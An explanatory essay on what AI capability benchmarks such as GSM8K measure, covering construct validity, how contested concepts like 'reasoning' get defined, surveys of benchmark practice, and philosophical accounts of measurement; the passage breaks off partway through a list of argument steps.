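# What AI capability tests measure, and who decides what a capability means

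## What a capability score is meant to show

An AI capability test is a set of tasks and a scoring rule for finding out what an AI system can do. Developers use these tests to compare versions of a model, and buyers use them to choose between products. The tests also carry some legal weight. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

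Test results usually reach the public as a short sentence, such as "this model is better at reasoning". But a software buyer and a psychologist can mean quite different things by everyday words like "reasoning" and "coding", so a test that suits one can mislead the other.

A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. A test records only what the model did on particular occasions, and most of the difficulty in interpreting scores comes from that difference.

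### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a good example for learning the vocabulary because it is simple and its makers explained most of their choices. OpenAI released it in 2021 with the paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues). It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, including 1,000 set aside for testing. Top models already scored above 95% on it in June 2024, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024).

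In one problem, paraphrased here, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver has to find how many each person gets. Four batches make 8 dozen, 8 dozen is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. Each problem is called an item. The metric is the rule that turns answers into a score. Here it is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if the model's final number equals the number in the answer key. A benchmark is the fixed set of items plus the metric.

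*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies "multi-step mathematical reasoning" as what GSM8K is meant to measure. This is a construct, an abstract property that people can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. The test items, the procedure for putting them to the model and the scoring rule together make up the operationalisation, which stands in for the construct in practice.

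The choices made in operationalising a capability can change the score considerably. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to write out its working before answering, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give the final answer straight away, it solved 5.2%. Each figure measures a model's performance under particular conditions, not its "real" mathematical reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues also observed that some solutions reached the right number by flawed reasoning. Exact match gives those solutions full marks because it ignores the working.

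### Three claims from one number

If a model scores 90% on 1,000 items like these, people use the score to support three increasingly broad claims: that the model answered 90% of these items correctly, that it would do about as well on similar items, and that it has the capability being tested.

A score is close to a plain record of how a model did on the test's own questions, provided the answer key is sound (Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors). Using the score to claim something about similar questions is a prediction. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) worked out the statistics of this difference for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's summary, *New Report*, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy"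 for performance across the wider population of similar questions.

Generalized accuracy is less certain than benchmark accuracy because the questions are a sample, and a different set could have produced a different score. The usual estimate of that uncertainty is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. For a model that scores 90% on 1,000 items, with one attempt at each, this is about 0.95 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 88% to 92%. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

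That formula assumes that the model has not seen the items before. If the questions have leaked into its training data, a high score may partly reflect memory. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiring people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They also checked that the two sets matched. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on the old ones, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Even the models that did worse had learned to solve some new problems. Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, solved more than half of them.

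The prediction held for the best models of 2024, but the published scores of some others were inflated. Inflated scores are still a concern. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see.

Deciding which problems count as "similar" takes judgment, though. Zhang and colleagues discarded some candidate problems to keep the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because earlier research had found that models struggled with bigger numbers. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the models in its study made more arithmetic errors as the numbers in GSM8K-style problems grew. Statistics cannot settle whether the cookie problem with seven-digit quantities is a similar item, so someone has to decide how far the population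 of questions extends.

In OpenAI's announcement of GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues make a still broader claim about capability, well beyond solving word problems about cookies. They describe producing correct arguments and recognising incorrect ones as key challenges for "more general AI", and grade-school maths as an "ideal testbed" for them. Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to judge such claims, using the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could conclude that it will also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Someone can check the first claim by giving the system those questions. The second needs much more evidence because it concerns a construct, and no single further test would settle it. In general, they argue, the further a claim is from what the test measured,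 the more evidence it needs.

### Evidence for what a score means

Specialists in educational and psychological testing call this the problem of validity. NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use. On this view a benchmark is never valid full stop. GSM8K scores might be good evidence about homework help and poor evidence about scientific research, and each use needs its own case. (Only about half of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues surveyed came with any such case.)

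The evidence comes in several kinds:

- Face validity means that the test looks like a test of the right thing. Word problems with several steps look like multi-step reasoning, which is reassuring but weak evidence.
- Content validity means that the items cover all the important parts of the construct. If someone's definition of mathematical reasoning includes proof, GSM8K falls short for that person.
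- Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct give similar results. Models that do well on GSM8K should tend to do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning.
- Discriminant validity means that the results stay distinct from those of tests for other constructs. If GSM8K put models in the same order as a trivia quiz, it would be hard to say that it measured reasoning in particular.
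- Criterion validity means that scores predict the real outcome people care about. For a company building a homework tutor, that might be the share of pupils' questions that the model explains correctly.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the test. Salaudeen and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a focus on olympiad problems would lead researchers to neglect other reasoning skills.

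Claims about abstract capabilities depend largely on convergent and discriminant evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats this evidence as central, because without it, researchers who see a model solve mathematical problems still lack grounds for treating "mathematical reasoning" as a distinct capability.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant evidence on a large scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the models' rankings across benchmarks, after setting aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Rankings on benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed, which is convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence was poor, because rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks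 about as well as they agreed with each other. A statistical model with one underlying ability also predicted the answers to individual items about as well as one with separate abilities for each benchmark.

This means that a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark is, so far, weak evidence that a model is better at reasoning rather than knowledge. It doesn't prove that the two are the same thing in a language model, because a single broad ability might raise every score at once and hide smaller differences, and Desai and colleagues did not remove its effect.

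Disagreement between tests is just as hard to interpret. When two reasoning benchmarks rank models differently, one of them may be a bad test, or, as Desai and colleagues say, the two may rest on different and equally legitimate ideas of reasoning. Correlations alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. It is also necessary to compare how each benchmark defines reasoning, and often no definition was written down.

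### Too little, or something else

The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a US report on school testing, names two major threats to a test's validity. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Construct irrelevance means the test also measures something else.

GSM8K leaves out most of mathematics, since it requires nothing beyond early algebra and nearly all its answers are positive whole numbers. A model's score can also rise because it remembers leaked problems, or fall because it makes a mistake in multiplication. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator to reduce such mistakes. Bean and colleagues think the benchmark should have dealt with this, for example by accepting an unevaluated expression as the answer, so that scores would not depend on whether testers supplied a calculator.

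Arithmetic is irrelevant if "mathematical reasoning" means working out which steps to take, but a shopkeeper who wants a model to check invoices would call it half the job. Reading raises the same question, because Cobbe and colleagues locate the main difficulty of their problems both in interpreting the question and in reasoning through the steps. People who define the construct differently can therefore disagree about whether a skill that an item requires is part of the construct or a contaminant.

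BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is a less debatable case. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that just reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

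The format of a question can also affect the score. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both versions test geography, but many people will pass only the second. When Desai and colleagues ran a regression on their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

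*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before testing, state what they exclude, and measure its components separately. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to choose constructs that a machine can score easily, which may not be the ones they care about.

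### The museum of everything

A month after GSM8K appeared, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no benchmark could measure a general capability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

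Raji and colleagues discussed two well-known benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. Researchers treated ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, as a test of visual recognition in general, yet about 45% of its images came from the United States and only around 1% each from China and India. GLUE was supposed to test general language understanding. Its makers collected 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licensing. They did not base the selection on a theory of what understanding consists of. In Raji and colleagues' view, adding more data would not make such benchmarks general. They wanted benchmarks to be used for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods, such as systematic test suites and error analysis, for broader questions.

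The argument is a good one against the biggest claims, and it still holds even though models have become far more general. It concerns how people choose the tasks, and a stronger model does not make that choice less arbitrary. The argument does not apply to smaller claims, and Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a test too narrow to establish "reasoning" can still support a more modest conclusion.

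### Whose coding?

Even with a well-scoped benchmark, someone must decide how much each part counts. In an invented example with two programming languages, model A solves 90% of the test items in Python and 40% of those in Go, while model B solves 80% and 70%. If a share *p* of the items are in Python and the rest are in Go, A's overall score is 90*p* + 40(1 − *p*) and B's is 80*p* + 70(1 − *p*).

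| Share of Python items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 80 |
| 80% | 80 | 78 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 50% | 65 | 75 |
| 0% | 40 | 70 |

A leads by two points when 80% of the items are in Python, and B leads by ten when the shares are equal. The models and the correct answers are the same in both cases. Neither weighting is an error. A company whose programmers work mostly in Python should use something like the 80% row, and one whose work is evenly split should use the 50% row. According to NCME's glossary, the weighting of a test's components depends on how someone wants to interpret the total.

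Leaving the items unweighted is still a choice about weighting, because languages with more items count for more, and the number of items may reflect only which problems were easy to collect. An average also treats a point in one area as worth the same as a point in another. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff on this: 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but anyone sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones would want 99% or more.

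Which model is better at coding depends on whose coding is meant. Publishing separate Python and Go scores lets readers weight each score by how much they use that language. Some newer tools go further and retrieve test items that match a user's description of their work.

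## From a contested word to a definition that can be measured

Someone who wants to test a model's "reasoning" has to settle on one meaning of the word before writing any questions. Social scientists have the same problem when they measure things like democracy or ideology. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described how to get from such a word to a number, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted their scheme to AI systems. It has four levels:

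- The background concept is the whole range of things that people mean by a word.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including the observable things that count as signs of the concept.
- The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials for measuring it, such as scoring rules and guidelines for annotators.
- The measurements are the results.

Wallach and colleagues name three steps from one level to the next: systematisation, operationalisation and application. They add a process called interrogation for checking the instruments and the results.

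### Mathematical reasoning at each level

Systematisation starts from the background concept, which for mathematical reasoning already has several meanings. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of software engineers who want to know how accurate a model's mathematics will be in a particular application, and cognitive scientists who want to compare it with human thinking. Wallach and colleagues point out that benchmark makers also describe the concept differently. Those behind MATH, a set of competition problems, write about "problem-solving abilities", while those behind FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by expert mathematicians, write about "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research".

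Neither phrase is specific enough to measure. Someone still has to decide what a model's output would look like if the model had the ability. Wallach and colleagues call these observable variables indicators, and they find several in existing mathematics benchmarks: whether the final answer is correct, whether the steps are correct, and whether any steps are redundant. The definition also needs a rule for combining the indicators, to settle whether a right answer counts if one of the steps was wrong, and whether a correct solution with redundant steps is worse than one without them.

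The product of this step is a written definition, with indicators and a combining rule but no test items or code. That makes it the easiest point for outsiders to join in. A maths teacher can argue that an answer without valid working shouldn't count, and an engineer can reply that her software only uses the answer. Neither of them needs to know how to prompt a model. (Wallach and colleagues mention policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities among those who could take part.)

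Operationalisation turns the definition into instruments. If the indicator is a correct final answer, checking for an exact match may be enough. If it is correct steps, the builders must choose whether mathematicians, cheaper annotators or another model will mark them. The markers need instructions on where one step ends and the next begins, and on how to mark a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Subject experts can help with the marking, but Wallach and colleagues think people outside machine learning will generally find instruments hard to engage with.

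In the application step, evaluators apply the instruments to a set of model outputs to produce the measurements. They also have to decide which problems the score should cover and how to sample from them. Bean and colleagues show how this can go wrong with AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. The four levels traditionally leave out sampling because social scientists often start with a dataset they already have, but AI evaluators usually have to choose the sample themselves.

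The definition of a capability can change which model ranks higher. In an invented example, two models attempt the same 100 problems. Model A gets 80 answers right, 65 of them with every step valid. Model B gets 75 right, 72 of them with every step valid. Model A is better at mathematical reasoning if the term means getting right answers, but Model B is better if it means reaching them by valid steps.

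Interrogation applies the kinds of validity evidence described earlier, and it may send people back to any previous step. Wallach and colleagues say that builders often have to repeat steps, and that cost or feasibility may lead them to revise the definition. Such revisions are reasonable, since a definition that is too expensive or impractical to test is not much use, but they can also favour whatever is easy to score.

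### Two kinds of dispute

Wallach and colleagues separate conceptual debates (is this the right definition?) from operational ones (does the test fit the definition?). GSM8K, for example, is scored by exact match on the final answer, ignoring the working. If mathematical reasoning is defined as getting the right answer, the scoring rule fits, and a critic who dislikes it is objecting to the definition. If the definition is reasoning correctly, the rule is faulty and the builders should fix it. Without a written definition, the critic and the builders can argue for a long time without finding out whether they disagree about the definition or the test.

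The two kinds of dispute also need different evidence. Whether valid steps matter depends on why someone wants the measurement, so running more models on more problems won't settle it. A tutor has reasons to care about the steps that an engineer may not have. People can check whether the markers applied the definition correctly, for instance by having others mark the same solutions.

The separation also helps when two reasoning benchmarks rank models differently. Wallach and colleagues explain that if both tests use the same systematised concept, the disagreement points to a fault in how the concept was operationalised. If the tests use different concepts, the cause could be the definitions, the tests or both. So it makes sense to start by comparing tests that share a definition.

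An instrument can also measure one meaning of a term well and another badly. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of hate speech, which some people understand as speech that promotes violence and others as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A politely worded argument that some group should lose its legal rights might be hate speech under the second definition but not the first. A classifier that ignores such arguments could therefore be accurate under the first definition and seriously flawed under the second, so someone has to pick a definition before anyone can judge whether the classifier measures hate speech.

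The two kinds of dispute sometimes overlap. Adcock and Collier used "indicator" for both the variable and the procedure that measures it, whereas Wallach and colleagues put the variable in the definition and the procedure in the instrument. Some choices that look like engineering details also change what is being measured. For example, researchers testing whether a model repeats its training data word for word have to decide whether a matching passage must be thirty tokens long (tokens are the short chunks of text that models process) or fifty. That choice affects arguments about privacy and copyright, so it belongs in the definition, where lawyers and authors can see it.

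### Choices that nobody wrote down

Builders who skip the definition still make all these choices in the test items, the annotators' instructions and the code. Sometimes even the builders don't know what the choices were. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, came with only broad definitions of a stereotype, and their makers relied on crowdworkers. According to Wallach and colleagues, the workers had to rely on their own understandings, which may have contradicted each other on, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. One CrowS-Pairs item reads "Afghanistan shares a border with Pakistan. Most people there are Muslim." A model may prefer this text just because it is true.

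Someone who sees only the final score cannot spot that problem. With a written definition, people can object before anyone builds the test. Wallach and colleagues imagine defining demeaning text as a set of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a social group to animals. People with disabilities might point out that the definition omits calling them "inspirational". To make the same objection to a finished classifier, they would first have to work out what it had learned to detect.

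Mathematics benchmarks are better than this, but still inadequate. Wallach and colleagues find that most are lightly systematised, since their makers usually indicate whether they are scoring answers or steps. But the definitions are incomplete, and the makers tend to confuse them with practical matters such as where the problems came from. Some scores also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which is hard to reconcile with any definition of reasoning.

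### How common is the problem?

Bean and colleagues provide the best available count. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out papers that were not about capabilities, did not present a benchmark with results, or needed audio or video. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, its F1 score, which combines the share of suitable papers it caught with the share of its picks that were suitable, was 84%. The 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 papers, applied the same criteria, also required that the benchmark be new or substantially changed, and kept 445.

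One reviewer coded each paper with a long questionnaire about the phenomenon (Bean and colleagues' word for the construct), the task, the metric and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories. The team had 46 papers reviewed twice to check how much the coding depended on the reviewer. Average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much, particularly for questions that require judgment, such as whether a definition is contested.

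| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no definition of the phenomenon | 21.8% | All 445 benchmarks |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% | Benchmarks that give a definition |
| Phenomenon is a composite of several abilities | 61.2% | All 445 benchmarks |
| Gives no evidence or argument for its validity | 46.6% | All 445 benchmarks |

The figure for contested definitions is the least certain. Bean and colleagues first give it as a share of the benchmarks with definitions, as in the table, which would make it about 37% of all 445. Later they give it as a share of all benchmarks. The totals in their published codebook differ from both, with 225 entries marked as contested, 203 as widely agreed and 27 as not defined. Some of this discrepancy may arise because the question asked reviewers whether the phenomenon had a widely agreed definition, so they could call "reasoning" contested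 even in a paper that never defined it. It is safe to say that about a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition, and that somewhere between 37% and half dealt with something whose meaning people dispute.

Other accounts combine the benchmarks that had a contested definition with those that had none. Branford and Kraft report that more than half fell into one of these two groups, which fits the first reading (37% contested and 22% undefined make 59%) but doesn't show how few had no definition. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), around half aimed to measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining" them. In the opinion piece *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and other contributors to the review write that about half of the papers gave no clear definition, although 78.2%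 gave a definition of some kind.

A definition can be clear even if people dispute it. For example, someone might define mathematical reasoning as reaching the right answer to a problem the model has not seen before. Many philosophers would reject that definition, but they would understand it. For a word like "reasoning", a clear definition that some people dispute is about the best anyone can expect.

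Measuring a composite phenomenon is also acceptable, provided that readers can see the parts. In the codebook, 261 entries measured the parts separately and 46 did not. The reviewers judged that the claims were consistent with the scope of the paper's own definition in 435 entries, and inconsistent in only 18. Benchmark makers seem to rarely claim more than they said they were measuring, though staying within a definition is easier when it is vague. Much of the confusion probably starts later, when other people read their own meaning into the score.

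The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are influential. It covers papers up to 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

### Getting builders to give their reasons

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations and a checklist for each:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition excludes and measure any parts separately. If there is no agreed definition, it can help to say what the phenomenon is not (repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning).
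2. Measure only the phenomenon. If answers must be in a strict format, test separately whether the model can produce that format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, for example by random sampling. Some 12.3% of all the benchmarks used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, and explain any changes to it.
5. Prepare for test questions to leak into training data, by checking for it and by keeping some items back.
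6. Use statistics to compare models. Only 16.0% of all the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.
7. Analyse the errors, to find out whether models fail because they lack the ability in question or for some other reason.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, by explaining the choices that lead from the definition to the final claim.

The second to seventh recommendations are operational. A team could follow them perfectly and still test the wrong thing for a particular user, so the first and last matter most for disputes about meaning. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, and suggest that makers publish the completed checklist and explain anything they skipped. The recommendations come from the reviewers' notes and a series of meetings, and nobody has yet shown that benchmarks built this way predict real performance better.

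A year earlier, *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a more demanding procedure, evidence-centred benchmark design, adapted from a method for designing school tests. Builders first write down what the benchmark will test, who will use the results, and how. They then work through five modules. The capability module covers what the benchmark measures and how its makers define it. The content module covers the pool of possible test items, and the assembly module covers which of them go into the test. The adaptation module covers how the model receives each item, including any examples in the prompt. The evidence module covers scoring each response and combining the scores.

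For every module, builders have to describe what they chose, justify it and support the justification with evidence. If they scored word problems by exact match, they would explain that a program compares the model's final number with the answer key. They would then argue that right numbers indicate sound reasoning. As evidence, they might have mathematicians mark a sample of solutions to see how often a right number came with valid working. Builders can describe their choice well without noticing that they haven't justified it or provided evidence.

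Liu and colleagues tried the procedure on three existing benchmarks and found that roughly this had happened. The makers of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE language test, aimed to measure general language understanding with tasks for abilities such as "causal reasoning". They did not define those abilities or explain how they add up to understanding. HELM, a much larger collection, reused BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, to measure social bias, among other things. BoolQ was not designed for this, and Liu and colleagues found no argument that it would work. When benchmark makers explained their choice of metric at all, they often said only that it was standard or followed earlier work.

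HELM defines more of its terms than SuperGLUE does, but it leaves users to decide which results are relevant to them. That is a fair approach for a benchmark with many kinds of user, though each user then has to check whether the results are valid for their purpose, and few will have the time.

Liu and colleagues studied a small sample of three benchmarks and read only the papers that introduced them, so they would have missed any explanations on a website or in the code. They admit that full documentation takes a lot of resources and that people might treat their 20-question worksheet as a box-ticking exercise. Still, starting from the intended use is a good idea, because it is hard to settle arguments about the right definition without knowing what it is for.

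### Is it worth the trouble?

Wallach and colleagues reply to several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current tests are flawed but "kind of work", and everyone uses them. They answer that this is no longer good enough now that so many people use AI systems for real work, and that a common process would make it easier to see when results are comparable.

The reply is persuasive for public claims and high-stakes decisions, but it doesn't address a stronger version of the objection, which is that a test can be useful without a definition. Suppose a company finds that models with higher scores on a mathematics test make fewer mistakes in its invoices. It can keep using the test without defining mathematical reasoning, because the score predicts what it cares about. It can't assume that the score will be informative for another company, or that the link will hold once developers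 start training models for that test. The four-level scheme also doesn't guarantee comparable results, because two teams could both follow it carefully and end up with incompatible definitions of reasoning. Readers would know why the scores differed, which is an improvement, but they still couldn't put them on the same scale.

Another objection is that testing AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues reply that people often use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so many of the concepts being tested involve people and society. This is clearly true of demeaning text, but less clearly true of mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs. Whether or not testing AI counts as social science, the scheme is useful whenever a word has several meanings and nobody can observe the thing directly. Both are true of mathematical reasoning. A proof checker can establish that a proof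 is correct, but not whether producing correct proofs is what a school or a research institute means by mathematical reasoning.

Wallach and colleagues are too optimistic about how much work their scheme takes. They say that people can use it without consulting social scientists or anyone else, and that it "shouldn't be a heavy lift" for those who already think about their assumptions. Some of the same researchers later co-wrote *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which calls systematisation "cognitively demanding and resource-intensive" and says that this is part of the reason people skip it.

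Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could reduce the work of turning a contested concept into a measurable definition. They used o3, a model OpenAI announced at the end of 2024, to draft definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. One method used a single prompt, and the other used several AI agents to review the literature, simulate a discussion among experts and revise the draft. For comparison, the researchers rewrote definitions from academic papers in the same format. One expert per concept scored all three versions from 1 to 5.

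The results were mixed. For hate-based rhetoric, all three versions got the lowest possible score for clarity, but the AI drafts scored 3 for how finely they divided up the concept, while the rewritten one scored 1. For digital empathy, the single prompt scored 4 for clarity and the more elaborate method scored 1. The AI drafts often contained contradictions or circular definitions. One defined the category "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity. The elaborate method at least produced a record of how the definition was reached, which people could inspect.

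The study was small, with two experts who were both co-authors, and newer models may write better drafts. Checking a single concept took each expert about 15 hours. A developer choosing between two versions of a model could reasonably decide that this is too long, but a regulator setting a legal threshold could not. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether people who work from such a definition label text more accurately, which is the benefit that would have to justify the time.

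## Philosophical accounts of when a test measures a capability

A careful definition of reasoning explains what a team means by the word, but not what would have to be true for a benchmark built from that definition to measure reasoning. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for about a century about what measurement requires. Their answers have different implications for what evidence to collect and whether two people who define reasoning differently can both be right.

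### When the test is the definition

The simplest account, operationalism, holds that the test defines the concept. It comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down. He had to find new ways to measure pressure, so he had good reason to wonder what a concept means where nobody can measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

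Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a house by laying a rod along it, and a large piece of land by sighting along beams of light and measuring angles. Bridgman thought that these were strictly two concepts and ought to have two names. People can use one name because nobody has detected a difference between the numbers the two methods produce.

If the method of measurement defines the concept, disputes about definitions disappear. GSM8K then measures the ability to get the right final number on GSM8K problems. A teacher who wants valid steps has a different concept in mind, and she can build a different test for it under a different name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the point that a method that defines its own concept is automatically valid, so it makes no sense to ask whether it works.

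A drawback of this view is that two different tests could never measure the same thing. GSM8K would measure one capability with a calculator and another without one, and changing the instructions would also change the capability being measured. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply endlessly, when science is supposed to find a simple and unified account of what people observe.

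Bridgman let people use one name for two procedures where they overlap and give the same results. But matching numbers aren't enough to justify a shared name. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. The match means nothing unless some concept connects the two measurements.

Operationalism also takes away the main reason for looking at benchmarks. A buyer wants to know how a model will do on work that nobody has given it yet, but Bridgman held that concepts are strictly meaningless where experiment hasn't reached. By 1938 he had admitted that his line about operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He was still right that when two tests share a name, it is up to their makers to show that they measure the same thing.

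### A place in a network

Psychologists in the early 1950s had a practical version of this problem. No single observation settles how anxious a person is, so they couldn't check an anxiety test against a correct answer. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs or to things people can observe. These laws can be loose statistical tendencies. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws a nomological network.

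They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Suppose that high scorers also seem tense to their fraternity brothers, that electric shocks disrupt their thinking more than other people's, and that the scores have almost nothing to do with social class or career aims. Anxiety then explains the scores better, because the whole pattern fits what psychologists believe about anxiety and doesn't fit ambition.

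Networks also deal with the objection to operationalism. Physicists can't measure the temperature of the sun the same way they measure the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, but they call both "temperature" because physical theory connects the two procedures to one quantity. Similarly, logic puzzles and planning tasks could both measure reasoning if a theory connected them to one capability.

To validate a reasoning benchmark on this account, its makers would have to write down what else should be true of models that reason well, then check whether it is. They might predict that those models are better at planning but no better at recalling obscure dates. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if practice raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A developer could run a similar experiment by training a model on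 puzzles like those in the benchmark and seeing whether it gets better at other kinds of reasoning.

Cronbach and Meehl also explain how to set limits on the share of a score that reflects the construct. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variation that two measures share. Suppose people define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that does reflect creativity is 0.60² = 36%. Creativity therefore seems to account for between 36% and 84% of the variation.

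This calculation depends heavily on the theory behind it. Suppose a reasoning benchmark correlates 0.80 with a knowledge test. If reasoning is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 64% of the variation in the benchmark's scores is irrelevant to reasoning, and its validity is doubtful. But if reasoning and knowledge normally go together, its makers should have expected a high correlation. So the overlap that Desai and colleagues found between rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks is hard to interpret without a view of how closely reasoning and knowledge should be related.

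Cronbach and Meehl describe two people, A and B, who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. A means overt assault, while B includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it doesn't. Each is right relative to their own network, but no public validation can satisfy them both. Test makers should therefore publish their network so that others can reject it. Anyone who does has to validate the test for themselves, which is hard for a small company that only wants to buy software.

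Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to use networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown as a result. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* calls for psychologists to move away from networks and to evaluate their theories separately from validating their tests.

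### An argument from score to decision

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, shifted attention from tests to what people conclude from the scores and do with them. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combines the meaning of a score, the values behind acting on it and the social consequences of using it into one concept of validity. Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure, most fully in his 2013 article *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. Under his procedure, people who use a test write out every step between the answers and their conclusion, then look for evidence for each step. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies his approach to machine learning and points out that one failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound.

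Suppose an insurer wants a model that can reason through claims, and plans to buy whichever one scores highest on a reasoning benchmark. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Scoring turns the model's answers into a number. The answer key has to be correct, and the scoring rule has to give credit for the right things.
2. Generalisation goes from that number to performance on similar questions. In NIST's terms, this is the step from benchmark accuracy to generalized accuracy, and leaked questions can undermine it.
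3. Extrapolation goes from test questions to real insurance claims. The insurer could check whether models with higher scores also do better on a sample of its past claims.
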